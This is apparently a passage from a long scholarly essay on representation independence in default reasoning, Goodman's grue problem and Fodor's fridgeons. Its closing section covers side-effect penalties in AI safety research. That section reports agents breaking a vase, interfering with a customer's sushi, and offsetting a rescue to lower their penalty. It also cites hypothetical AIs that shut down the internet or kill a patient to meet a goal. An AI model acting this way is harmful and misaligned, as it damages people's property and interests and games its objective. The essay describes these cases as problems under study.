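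Halpern and Koller call an inference procedure representation independent if, for every legitimate mapping f from one set of states to another, a knowledge base KB yields a conclusion θ exactly when f(KB) yields f(θ). A mapping may convert feet into metres, or it may split one state into several, as when "colourful" becomes "red or blue or green".

A representation-independent inference procedure that also ignores irrelevant information can be proved to be essentially entailment. For knowledge bases that contain only non-probabilistic facts, such as the axioms circumscription starts from, representation independence alone is enough for this result. Every procedure that meets a stricter condition, robustness, is also essentially entailment. Robustness requires that conclusions about one set of states not change when we add constraints that merely link it to another set.

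Representation independence also conflicts with assuming that two statements are independent when nothing is known about them. Let three lamps be on independently, each with probability 1/2. "Lamp 1 or lamp 2 is on" has probability 3/4, and so does "lamp 1 or lamp 3 is on". If these two statements were independent, both would be true with probability 9/16, but the actual figure is 10/16 because lamp 1 can make both true at once. A different vocabulary could use these two statements as its atoms, and a reasoner who knew nothing about them would then assume that they were independent.

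Halpern and Koller conclude that anyone who wants nontrivial conclusions must accept some dependence on representation. They therefore limit the mappings under which conclusions must stay the same. If some atoms stand for colours and others for birds, a reasoner may want the same answers after "colourful" becomes "red or blue or green", but has no reason to want them after "red" becomes "sparrow". They use relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another, to construct procedures that are invariant under a chosen class of mappings. One of these procedures still assumes independence by default and is invariant under a natural class. Choosing the class requires knowing what the atoms mean.

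### What Jaeger's construction saves and loses

Manfred Jaeger proposed a definition of representation independence in 1996 that applies to nonmonotonic logics in general as well as to probabilities. Two knowledge bases are representational variants if they translate the same information from a common, poorer language. A representation-independent method must draw the same conclusions from both about anything the common language can express. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger 1998) gives the example of "there is life on Mars", which can become "there is plant life or animal life on Mars" in one richer language and some other compound statement in another.

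Maximum entropy fails this test. If the only constraint is that the probability of life is at most 0.9, it gives life a probability of 0.5. If "life" is replaced with "plant life or animal life", there are four states, three of which include life, and the probability becomes 0.75.

Jeff Paris proved in 1994 that no method that always selects a single distribution can pass the test. The case where nothing is known shows why. An unknown statement and its negation are interchangeable, so each must have probability 1/2. But "both plant and animal life", "plant life only" and "neither" are also possible translations of an unknown statement, so each of them would have probability 1/2 too. These three are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

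Jaeger's construction therefore allows some probabilities to be ranges instead of single values. It first finds the coarsest division of the states that can still express the given constraints. For linear constraints, a program can do this in polynomial time. The construction then applies the original method to the cells of this division and assumes nothing about how each cell's probability is distributed among its states. In the Mars example, the cells are "life" and "no life" in either language, so life has probability 0.5 in both. Plant life can have any probability from 0 to 0.5.

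If the original method is unaffected by extra states of probability zero, as maximum entropy is, the new method is representation independent. It ignores irrelevant information if the original did. It also keeps a weak form of independence, which restricts only the upper and lower bounds of the probabilities. If nothing is known about two statements, these bounds are 0 and 1, so the reasoner does not conclude that the statements are independent.

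The construction based on maximum entropy loses continuity. If the probability of life is constrained to be at most 0.999, the construction gives 0.5. If the limit is 1, there is no constraint, the division has only one cell, and the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Jaeger defends this jump by arguing that even a very weak constraint introduces a concept that the reasoner has to take into account.

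The method also violates the principle that adding something already inferred should change nothing. In the Mars example, the method implies that plant life has probability at most 0.5. If we add this as a constraint, plant life must have its own cell, so the cells become "plant life", "animal life only" and "no life". Each has probability 1/3, and the probability of life rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The result no longer depends on the vocabulary, but it does depend on which concepts the constraints mention.

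Not everyone regards representation independence as desirable. In 1997, Paris and Alena Vencovská argued that the choice to write "plant life or animal life" instead of "life" is relevant information and may properly affect the result. This is reasonable if the writer chose the words to fit the subject, but less so if the words are column headings from a database designed for another purpose.

Jaeger also distinguishes a milder condition, that adding an atom the premises don't mention should not change existing conclusions. Suppose we know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, whereas the centre of mass, which is the average over all permitted distributions, gives 0.75. If we add an atom for whether the coin is a quarter, maximum entropy still gives 0.6, but the centre of mass falls to about 0.73. Maximum entropy meets this milder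 condition, although its conclusions can still change when the same situation is redescribed in a different vocabulary.

### Default rules as part of the input

Some well-known methods of default reasoning appear to be language independent. They take as input any facts and a list of rules of the form "if A, then usually B". A world keeps such a rule if A and B are both true in it, and breaks it if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the rule does not apply.

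Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) sorts the rules into levels. A rule belongs to the lowest level if some possible case follows it without breaking any other rule. System Z then sets these rules aside and repeats the test on the rest. Suppose the rules are that birds usually fly, penguins are usually birds and penguins usually do not fly. The first rule is at the lowest level because an ordinary flying bird follows it and breaks nothing. The two penguin rules are one level higher because a penguin that follows both is a bird that does not fly, which breaks the first rule.

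A world's rank depends on the highest-level rule it breaks, and worlds that break no rule rank lowest. B follows from A if the lowest-ranked world where A and B are both true ranks below every world where A is true and B is false. A world where a penguin is a bird and does not fly breaks only the lower-level rule that birds fly, while a world where a penguin flies breaks the higher-level rule that penguins do not fly. It therefore follows that penguins do not fly, without anyone having to specify a priority.

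Daniel Lehmann's lexicographic inference (1995) uses the same levels but counts the broken rules on each, starting with the highest. A flying penguin that is a bird breaks one higher-level rule, and one that is not a bird breaks two. Lexicographic inference therefore implies that a flying penguin is still a bird. System Z does not settle this, because it uses only the highest level at which any rule is broken.

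Haldimann and Beierle (2022), in *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders*, prove that both methods are language independent. Their example is two programs on a computer. One vocabulary has an atom for each program's internet access. Another keeps the first program's atom but replaces the second's with an atom for a firewall setting that lets exactly one program through. Both vocabularies describe the same four situations, so one can pair their worlds and translate every rule. A world then breaks a rule exactly when its counterpart breaks the translated rule. The only information the methods use about a world is which rules it breaks, so their conclusions translate as well.

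Mukesh Dalal's method for revising beliefs (1988) is not language independent, because it measures the distance between worlds by counting the atoms whose values differ, and replacing the atoms alters those distances. The method moves to the closest worlds in which the new information is true. Suppose we believe that both programs have access and then learn that the first does not. With an atom for each program, we change one value and conclude that the second program still has access. In the vocabulary with the firewall setting, leaving that setting unchanged means that neither program has access. Preserving the second program's access would require changing both atoms, so we conclude that the second program has lost access too.

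These positive results do not contradict the argument about facts alone. Haldimann and Beierle require an empty list of rules to yield nothing beyond classical logic. Every conclusion that goes beyond classical logic therefore comes from the rules, so a recoding has to translate them along with the facts. This is comparable to translating a circumscription policy. Substituting tautologies and contradictions for atoms can still turn a sensible rule into "a tautology is usually false", which no ranking of worlds can satisfy.

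Language independence is also useful for revising beliefs. A set of beliefs is easier to revise if it splits into parts that share no atoms, because only the relevant part needs revision. The belief that two lamps match connects the atoms a and b, so it does not split between them. If the language instead uses a and c, where c means "the lamps match", the belief is just c and leaves a free. Haldimann and Beierle show that a revision method that is language independent and handles ordinary splits correctly also handles splits that appear only after a translation.

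### Two kinds of translation

The translations considered so far pair worlds one to one. *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference* (Heyninck, Booth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from a wider class. It takes both classes from a 2014 paper by Pierre Marquis and Nicolas Schwind, who applied them to belief change.

In a belief-amount preserving translation, each atom becomes a formula of the new language, and each old world corresponds to exactly one new world. One example leaves a unchanged and translates b as "a if and only if b", which is how one would recode the two lamps. An atom independence preserving translation may also split an old world into several new ones, provided that every new world comes from exactly one old world. For example, a can become "c or d" while b stays the same. The translation of "colourful" into three colours is also of this second kind.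 Because the second class of translations includes the first, independence under it is the stronger condition.

System Z and lexicographic inference satisfy both conditions. To show that the conditions differ, Heyninck and colleagues construct a variant of System Z that breaks ties between worlds. For each world, it counts the worlds in which every rule has the same status as in that world, and it prefers the world with the higher count. Splitting worlds can change these counts, although a one-to-one translation preserves them, so the variant satisfies only the weaker condition. Maximum entropy is also sensitive to splitting, because it distributes probability evenly over states and splitting a state gives its description a larger share.

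### When equivalent rules give different conclusions

Lexicographic inference does not depend on the vocabulary, but Heyninck and colleagues found that its conclusions can change when someone adds a rule equivalent to an existing one. Their example, put in terms of birds, starts with two rules, that birds usually fly and that birds usually sing. Suppose we learn that a certain bird does only one of the two. Either possibility breaks one rule, so we can't conclude whether the bird flies or sings.

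We can now add the rule that birds are usually singing birds, which is broken in exactly the same worlds as the rule that birds usually sing. A bird that only flies now breaks two rules, while one that only sings still breaks one, so it follows that the bird sings. The added rule was equivalent to an existing one and already followed from the list, as in the example of plant life on Mars.

Heyninck and colleagues fix this by counting equivalent rules only once. Their version of lexicographic inference satisfies both kinds of language independence. It draws at least as many conclusions as System Z, but no more than ordinary lexicographic inference.

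The repair does not help if somebody merges two rules into one. The rules "lamp A is usually on" and "lamp B is usually on" can be merged into "both lamps are usually on", and a ranking of worlds satisfies the pair exactly when it satisfies the single rule. If the lamps are unrelated and we learn that lamp B is off, we would like to keep the rule about lamp A and infer that it is on. The merged rule doesn't support this inference, because it is broken whether or not lamp A is on.

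Heyninck and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for the broad class of methods that rank worlds and treat two worlds alike if they satisfy and violate the same rules. No such method can both yield the same conclusions from the pair as from the single rule and keep unrelated rules independent of each other.

| Method | Unaffected by recoding | Unaffected by an added equivalent rule | Unaffected by merging rules | Keeps unrelated rules independent |
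|---|---|---|---|---|
| System Z | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lexicographic inference | yes | no | no | yes |
| Repaired version | yes | yes | no | yes |

Merging the two rules does not change System Z's conclusions, because System Z already treats them like the single rule. Once lamp B is off, it no longer infers that lamp A is on.

Makinson faced a similar dilemma with a method that uses background assumptions instead of rules. The method combines the premises with each largest set of assumptions consistent with them and infers whatever follows from every such combination. Suppose the assumptions are "lamp A is on" and "lamp B is on", and we learn that lamp B is off. We can then infer that lamp A is on, but we couldn't if the only assumption were "lamps A and B are both on".

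If we try to remove the difference by including everything that the assumptions entail, nothing remains beyond classical consequence whenever the premises contradict the assumptions. For example, "lamp B is on or lamp A is off" becomes an assumption. Together with the news that lamp B is off, it implies that lamp A is off, which cancels the inference that lamp A is on. Hosni reports that Makinson suggests restricting the form in which one may write the assumptions, among other remedies. Hosni doubts that this is plausible as a model of how people reason.

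The difference in effect between one rule and two is not obviously a fault. Two rules allow one lamp to be an exception without the other, whereas once either lamp is off, the single rule implies nothing about the other. McCarthy faced the same choice in deciding whether two defaults should share an aspect. Adding a duplicate is harder to defend, because writing the same rule twice adds no information about birds, unless the writer repeats it for emphasis.

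A language-independent method replaces the choice of predicates with a choice of default rules. Suppose two people use lexicographic inference and both know that at least one of lamps A and B is on. One adopts the rule that each lamp is usually off and concludes that exactly one is on. The other adopts the rules that A is usually off and that the lamps usually differ, and concludes that only B is on. Both conclusions follow in any vocabulary. The two people disagree about how the lamps usually behave, which they can investigate by watching them. But to turn their observations into a rule about new cases, they must still decide which properties to generalise.

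## Grue, fridgeons and the search for privileged predicates

Someone who watches two lamps for a month can describe their behaviour with different predicates, and then generalise from it in different ways. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in 1954 with an invented colour word, "grue". He was writing about induction, the step from observed cases to new ones, which is also how people arrive at many of their default rules. The law of inertia raises a very similar problem, because the choice of predicates determines what counts as staying the same.

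### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the problem with two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the generalisation that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son does not support the generalisation that all the men in the room are third sons. The two generalisations have the same logical form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is supported.

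Goodman's example makes the difficulty worse. Choose some future time t. A thing is grue if somebody examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Bleen is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and since all those examinations took place before t, every one of those emeralds is also grue. If support depends only on the number of favourable cases, "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". But for an emerald that nobody examines until after t, the first hypothesis predicts blue and the second predicts green. (No emerald has to change colour. If all emeralds are grue, the ones found late were blue all along.)

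It is tempting to reject "grue" because its definition mentions a time. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that induction should use only predicates whose definitions mention no particular time or place. Goodman's answer was that this depends on which words one starts with:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
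| Blue | bleen | grue |

The first two rows define the odd words in terms of the ordinary ones, and the last two do the reverse. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to explain what "green" means.

Respectable predicates can also have definitions that change with time. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, points out that "at home" meant three different addresses while he was a graduate student. It was still safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day.

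### The stone that stays the same

For minimal change we need a version of grue that applies to a thing at a time. In the version White uses, a stone is grue at a moment before t if it is green then, and grue at t or later if it is blue then. Suppose a stone is always either green or blue, it is green now, and the only fluent subject to inertia is "green" in one vocabulary and "grue" in the other.

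| Future | Changes in "green" | Changes in "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| The stone stays green | none | one, at t |
| The stone turns blue at t | one, at t | none |

If we assume the fewest changes, we predict a green stone in the first vocabulary and a blue one in the second. Comparing the sets of changes by inclusion instead of by size gives the same two predictions, because the empty set is a proper subset of every other set. The fluent k, which made the victim of the Yale shooting survive, worked the same way.

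If "green" and "grue" are both supposed to persist, each of the two futures contains one change and neither set of changes contains the other, so inertia no longer predicts the stone's colour after t. It still rules out a change of colour at any other time, because "green" would then change once and "grue" twice, including at t. That set of changes properly contains the set for a stone that stays green.

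White's claim that the frame problem reduces to the grue problem concerns McCain and Turner's system, in which every fact needs an explanation and a fluent's keeping its value counts as its own explanation. He rewrites the system in terms of trajectories, each of which specifies a value for every moment, such as "always green". One can recover every statement about what is true when from the trajectories and the times, so the new language loses nothing. One can also graft one trajectory onto another by following the second before t and the first from t onwards. Grafting "always blue" onto "always green" yields "always grue", and grafting "always bleen" onto "always grue" yields "always green".

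In this language, the persistence rule means that remaining on a primitive trajectory needs no further explanation. A green stone therefore stays green if the primitive trajectories are "always green" and "always blue", but turns blue at t if they are "always grue" and "always bleen". The rules for the initial situation and for the effects of actions have the same form in both cases. White concludes that once the logic is in order, the only remaining question is which primitives persist. He thinks logic cannot answer it, because the right primitives must reflect the causal structure of the world.

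James Fetzer went further in 1991 and called the frame problem an instance of the problem of induction, because both require us to justify some inferences about the future rather than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as highly controversial. White's claim is narrower and better supported, because he derives it from the rules of a particular system.

But the two problems do not have quite the same solution. White observes that valid inference seems to carry over to disjunctions, but that being a primitive that explains its own persistence does not. Anyone entitled to predict that lamp A will be on is also entitled to predict that at least one lamp will be on. Yet making "the room is lit" a frame fluent prevented the prediction that lamp B would stay off. A predicate can therefore be good for making predictions but a bad choice of frame fluent, so a criterion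 that excludes grue may not exclude "the room is lit".

### One switch and every particle

Jerry Fodor raised a different difficulty in 1987. The usual justification for the law of inertia is that most actions leave most things as they were. This seems true of everyday actions such as moving a cup or painting a wall, though not of setting off a bomb. Fodor asked what "most things" covers. He called a particle a fridgeon at any time when his fridge is on. Each time he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so at least as many properties change as there are particles.

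The effect is easy to write down, since a single axiom can state that all particles are fridgeons exactly when the fridge is on. Fodor questioned the justification for assuming that most properties survive most actions. Whether they do depends on which predicates we count, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia compares his argument with Goodman's.

How much harm a fridgeon does depends on how one compares changes. Suppose an electricity meter slows down, and the axioms allow two explanations: the fridge went off, or lamps A and B both did. Counting changes favours the fridge, since that explanation involves one change and the other involves two. Now add a fluent "is a fridgeon" for each of ten particles. If the fridge went off, all ten particles also stopped being fridgeons, which makes eleven changes, so counting favours the lamps. Comparison by set inclusion keeps both explanations, with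 or without the added fluents, because neither set of changes contains the other.

This is true of any fluent that merely copies another. Because the copy changes exactly when the original does, adding it never affects whether one set of changes is a subset of another, and the minimal models stay the same however many copies are added. Grue changes at t exactly if green does not, so it is not a copy of green, and adding it alters which models are minimal whether sets of changes are compared by size or by inclusion.

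"Is a fridgeon" is a copy of "the fridge is on" only as long as particles remain particles. If a particle can cease to exist, "is a fridgeon" combines two fluents, "is a particle" and "the fridge is on". Suppose the fridge is off and Fodor switches it on. If a particle survives, "the fridge is on" and "is a fridgeon" both change. If it vanishes at that moment, "the fridge is on" and "is a particle" change, while "is a fridgeon" stays false. As with the lit room, neither set of changes contains the other, so with "is a fridgeon" among the frame fluents, inertia no longer rules out that switching on a fridge destroys a particle.

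### Keeping fridgeons out of the database

Fodor aimed his example at programs that update only the records they have reason to change, which researchers call the sleeping-dog strategy. If such a program stored facts about fridgeons, he argued, it would have to revise indefinitely many of them whenever his fridge was switched on or off. Excluding such facts would require a rule that separates "kooky" concepts from sensible ones, and nobody knows how to write that rule.

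The philosopher Eric Lormand replied in *Framing the frame problem* (Lormand 1990), reprinted in *Epistemology and Cognition* (Fetzer 1991), that no such rule is necessary. He gives the program three kinds of memory: a database of facts, a dictionary of definitions, and a working memory for temporary results. Only basic concepts go into the database. If the program is told that Nancy the neutron is a fridgeon, it looks up the definition and stores two facts, that Nancy is a particle and that Fodor's fridge is on. If it is later asked whether Nancy is a fridgeon, it works out the answer and then erases it. When Fodor turns the fridge off, the program changes only one record.

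Lormand relaxes the rule for defined concepts that a program uses constantly, such as "vegetable crisper", and lets the program store them for convenience. A program that constantly needed facts about individual fridgeons would have to keep billions of records up to date, but he blames this on the program's peculiar needs.

The reply works for fridgeons because there is a practical reason to treat "the fridge is on" as basic. If the fridge were instead defined as being on when some particle is a fridgeon, a single fact about a kitchen would take up as many records as there are particles. There is no such difference between "green" and "grue". A database needs a thousand entries to describe a thousand stones with either word, and each word is as easy to define from the other. Counting revisions doesn't settle the choice either, because the entries for "grue" need revising at t if the stones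 stay green, and the entries for "green" do if the stones turn blue. The designer would already have to know what the stones will do to tell which vocabulary will need fewer revisions.

Lormand accepts that a program still has to learn which basic facts to infer from which others, but he regards this as a familiar problem for every reasoning system, whether or not it uses the sleeping-dog strategy. This is a fair defence of the strategy against Fodor. However, it takes the list of basic concepts as given, and Goodman's problem is about that list.

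### Habit, instinct and geometry

Goodman's own answer relied on how people have used predicates in the past. They have used "green", or words true of the same things, in far more generalisations than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. If two hypotheses conflict and have done equally well so far, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is fit to extend to new cases if some cases support it, none contradict it, some remain untested, and all the hypotheses that conflict with it have been overridden. If two conflicting hypotheses pass the other tests and neither predicate is better entrenched, neither hypothesis is fit to extend.

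Goodman thought David Hume had shown that nothing can guarantee future success, so it is no objection to his view that past usage cannot. For Goodman, we justify an inference by showing that it follows rules that agree with our considered judgments, once we have adjusted the rules and the judgments to fit each other.

A more serious objection is that the record of usage also comes from before t. White asks how we know whether the concept we now use is green or grue. Every stone that anyone has called "green" so far was also grue at the time. Past uses of the word therefore fit both predicates, and counting them does not show which is entrenched.

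Entrenchment is also a poor guide when science needs a new word. Titelbaum gives the example of a chemist in the late eighteenth century who had to choose between "phlogiston", an older word from a theory that failed, and Lavoisier's new term "oxygen". Entrenchment has a further drawback for choosing frame fluents, because it favours "lit", which people have long used to describe rooms.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced the preference to human nature instead of language, specifically to an "innate flair that we have for natural kinds". He connected grue with a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. A black raven supports "all ravens are black". That statement is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", which a green leaf seems to support, so the leaf also seems to support the claim about ravens. Quine's solution was that a predicate may be suitable for induction while its negation is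 not. "Non-raven" is unsuitable because, unlike "raven", it does not pick out a kind.

Circumscription also treats a predicate and its negation differently, since minimising Ab allows the conclusion that Tweety flies and minimising Normal may not. The law of inertia treats them alike, because a fluent changes exactly when its negation does. Restricting frame fluents to natural kinds and excluding their negations would therefore not change the predictions.

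An inborn sense of similarity could explain why people expect future emeralds to be green, but whether that expectation is correct is a separate question. Quine appealed to natural selection, arguing that creatures whose expectations regularly failed would have left fewer descendants. But selection has operated only on the past, and until t a creature that expected grue emeralds would have done exactly as well as one that expected green ones.

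Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties around 1990. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. A natural property corresponds to a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its members. Green meets this test because any hue between two greens is green. Representing grue requires adding a time dimension, and the resulting region switches from green to blue at t, so it is not convex. For example, a green stone just before t and a blue stone long after t are both grue, but the straight line between them includes a stone just after t that is almost as green as the first and therefore not grue.

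This test gives the intuitively right answer and explains why "grue" strikes people as gerrymandered. But convexity depends on the coordinates. If somebody exchanged the hue values of green and blue for all times from t onwards, grue would occupy one unbroken block and green would be split. Gärdenfors can answer that human perception supplies the dimensions, which makes his theory a more precise account of the inborn sense of similarity, with the same limitation. The test would not exclude the lit room either, because the brightness of a room is as good a dimension as any, and "lit" covers a single stretch of it.

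### Reaching the truth with few changes of mind

Schulte tried to justify the preference for green without appealing to words, instincts or dimensions. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* (Schulte 2001), he asks which methods of inquiry reach the truth, reach it soon, and change their conclusions as rarely as possible.

Suppose emeralds turn up one at a time. The candidate hypotheses are "all emeralds are green" and, for every number n, "the emeralds before the n-th are green and the rest are blue". The latter are versions of "all emeralds are grue" with different critical times. Schulte requires a method to settle eventually on the correct hypothesis, whichever it is. He also requires that no other such method settles at least as early in every case and earlier in some. Among the methods that meet both conditions, he prefers those that change hypothesis the fewest times in the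 worst case.

One method is to predict that all emeralds are green until a blue one appears. The first blue emerald reveals the critical time, so this method changes its hypothesis at most once. Suppose another method predicts, after ten green emeralds, that blue will start with the twentieth. If the twentieth is green, the method has to drop that prediction. It must at some point switch to "all emeralds are green", since it would otherwise never reach the truth if they all are. A blue emerald may then turn up and force a second change. The same can happen to any method that predicts a grue pattern after only green emeralds. Schulte proves that the method which predicts green is the only one to satisfy all his requirements.

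The argument uses only facts about which observations rule out which candidates. Translation into "grue" and "bleen" preserves these facts, so a speaker of that language who has the same candidates gets the same advice.

Schulte acknowledges that the result depends on which hypotheses the inquirer takes seriously. If there is a latest critical time, say the hundredth emerald, then two methods tie. One predicts green, and the other predicts that the hundredth emerald will be blue. An inquirer using the second method also changes her mind at most once, because a blue emerald before the hundredth reveals the critical time, and a green hundredth emerald leaves "all emeralds are green" as the only remaining hypothesis.

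A different list of candidates can reverse the advice. Suppose the critical time for "grue" is the fifth emerald. The candidates are now "all emeralds are grue" and, for every n, the hypothesis that the emeralds before the n-th are grue and all the rest are bleen. "All emeralds are green" is still on the list, as the case where n is 5. This list is the old one with the colours exchanged from the fifth emerald on, so Schulte's proof applies to it step by step. The only efficient method now begins by predicting that the fifth emerald will be blue.

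The original list allowed at most one change of colour, from green to blue, and that restriction already defines change in terms of green. Schulte's result is still a gain, because it replaces a question about words with a question about which courses of events are possible, and scientists can sometimes give reasons for their answers to the second question. It does not help someone who can form a view about what is possible only after deciding which predicates to trust.

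### What evidence leaves unranked

Each of these answers relies on a preference that does not come from the evidence. Titelbaum argues that any account of how evidence supports one hypothesis over another must do this. He assumes that such support is objective, meaning it depends only on the evidence and the two hypotheses and is the same for everyone. He also assumes that evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another without logically settling either, which is necessary for learning from experience.

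If evidential support treats all properties alike, evidence should favour neither of two hypotheses when exchanging some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. Titelbaum proves that this condition contradicts the assumption that evidence can favour a hypothesis it does not logically settle. Whenever the evidence and the hypotheses have no special logical connections, one can construct a language, at least as expressive as the original, that allows such an exchange.

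For example, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. One hypothesis is that the next emerald, first examined after t, will be green, and the other is that it will be grue. Exchanging "green" and "grue" turns each hypothesis into the other but leaves this evidence unchanged. If the evidence nevertheless favours the green hypothesis, green must have been treated differently from grue before anybody examined an emerald.

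The theorem is related to the impossibility theorems about recoding and default reasoning, but Titelbaum draws a wider conclusion from it. The theorem applies to inference to the best explanation, a preference for simple theories and the judgment of an experienced scientist, because each starts from evidence and two hypotheses and ends with a verdict. They must therefore favour certain properties in advance, although many philosophers took Goodman to have refuted only theories that judge support by the form of sentences.

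Titelbaum illustrates this with a diagram of possible worlds. A circle represents the evidence, which rules out the worlds outside it. The evidence does not rank the worlds inside, so if some seem more probable than others, that is because of how they were arranged before the circle was drawn. Similarly, axioms rule out models, and the circumscription policy ranks those that remain.

The ranking could come from David Lewis's metaphysics. Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning they mark real similarities between things and figure in the laws of nature, while most are arbitrary collections. If green is more natural than grue, evidence could favour the hypothesis that emeralds are green for a reason independent of human language or instinct.

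Titelbaum objects that nobody could find out from evidence which properties are natural, though he does not deny that there may be some. An observation does not show whether the property observed is natural, so an inquirer would have to judge which list of natural properties the evidence supports, and they would already need the list to make that judgement.

Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to natural properties, other things being equal, a view known as reference magnetism. This view does not let us identify the natural properties just by looking at our own vocabulary. A chemist who was unsure about "phlogiston" and "oxygen" could not have learned from a general theory of reference which of the two words referred to something natural.

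Titelbaum argues that we cannot escape the circle by adjusting the list of properties and our judgments about evidence together until they agree. If people with different starting points end up with different results, evidential support is not the same for everyone. If they all end up with the same result, including those who started with grue in place of green, the process of adjustment favours green.

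He considers two ways to keep support objective. People might know without any evidence which properties are special, or evidence might support hypotheses in ways that nobody can recognise. He finds both hard to defend and prefers to let support depend partly on the person, for example on the categories they start with. Two people with the same evidence could then reasonably reach different conclusions. A defence of one set of categories would have to cite something besides their shared evidence, though this does not make every set equally good.

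### What circumscription leaves to its user

No formal feature marks the predicates that circumscription should minimise, just as none marks the predicates that induction should generalise. "Green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other, using definitions of the same form, and so can "lamp B is on" and "the lamps match". Testing a definition for mentions of time, disjunctions or negations therefore gives different results depending on which predicates one starts with.

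Goodman used grue against theories of confirmation that were meant to determine, from the form of sentences, which observations support which generalisations. Grue was a counterexample because those theories gave generalisations about grue the same support as generalisations about green. In circumscription, the user supplies the default that birds fly, rather than inferring it from observed birds, and declares which predicates to minimise. If the user makes "grue" the frame fluent, the conclusion that the stone will turn blue follows correctly from what was declared, so grue cannot refute circumscription as it refuted those theories.

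McCarthy took a similar view of Quine's problem in an unpublished file, *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987). He wrote that successful artificial intelligence has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that this seemed to be one to evade. A baby who sees a black raven has no language in which to state that all non-black things are non-ravens, so the puzzle about leaves does not arise for it. He suggested that a robot could likewise form its hypotheses in a restricted language, in which a sentence need not have a contrapositive, and use a richer language to reason about those hypotheses. He left open what the restricted language should contain. He also remarked that babies have built-in prejudices about which similarities matter, and learn "apple" more easily than "yellow".

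This evasion leaves the problem to whoever designs the robot's language. That is harmless if the policy is a convention, like the understanding between customer and carpenter that a bird cage has a top. But if the policy is supposed to yield true predictions, a designer who declares "green" a frame fluent is assuming that stones keep their colour. If somebody then sees that a stone has turned blue, adding this observation as an axiom removes the prediction that the stone would be green, but does not correct the policy. "Green" remains a frame fluent, and circumscription still predicts that the stone will stay blue.

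## Side-effect penalties and the description of the state

Since about 2015, AI safety researchers have tried to turn an idea similar to the law of inertia into an instruction that an AI agent should leave most things as they were while it does its task. They add a side-effect penalty to the agent's objective, which penalises changes that the task does not require. To calculate the penalty, a designer has to define what counts as a change, and that definition depends on how the designer describes the state of the world.

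### Why designers penalise side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such accident may not be feasible.

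A footnote in the paper links this difficulty to the frame problem, where listing everything an action leaves unchanged is just as impractical. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) draw the same comparison in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In both cases, the proposed remedy is a general preference for small changes. The justification is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better.

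Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered a more drastic danger. A very powerful AI whose goal is to filter spam might shut down the internet, and one whose goal is to cure a patient's cancer might kill the patient, since that would also destroy the cancer cells. They hoped that such goals would become safe if the AI also had to keep its overall impact low, without anyone having to list the possible harms.

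### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choices that go into a penalty. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The function d measures how far s′ deviates from the baseline state b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

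The penalty's weight is meant to distinguish necessary changes from unnecessary ones. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a slightly longer path, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, whereas a strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

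If β is too small, the penalty does not prevent harm, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers β in steps may jump straight from a value that makes the agent inactive to one that makes it unsafe. *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for breaking rules on the way to a goal, reports an extreme case. When agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, their task success fell to zero in every run.

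The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eaten sushi is a deviation from the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes this incentive because the customer would have eaten the sushi.

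The inaction baseline has a different fault, known as offsetting. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward for the rescue, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

A stepwise inaction baseline prevents this by comparing the effects of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline. But some offsetting is useful. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door, so closing it counts as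 a deviation. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway.

Even after the baseline is chosen, the measure of deviation determines which differences from the baseline matter, and that measure depends on the vocabulary for describing states.

### Distance over a list of variables

The simplest measure represents each state as a list of variables and adds up their differences from the baseline. If every variable has two values and the same weight, the distance is the number of variables that differ.

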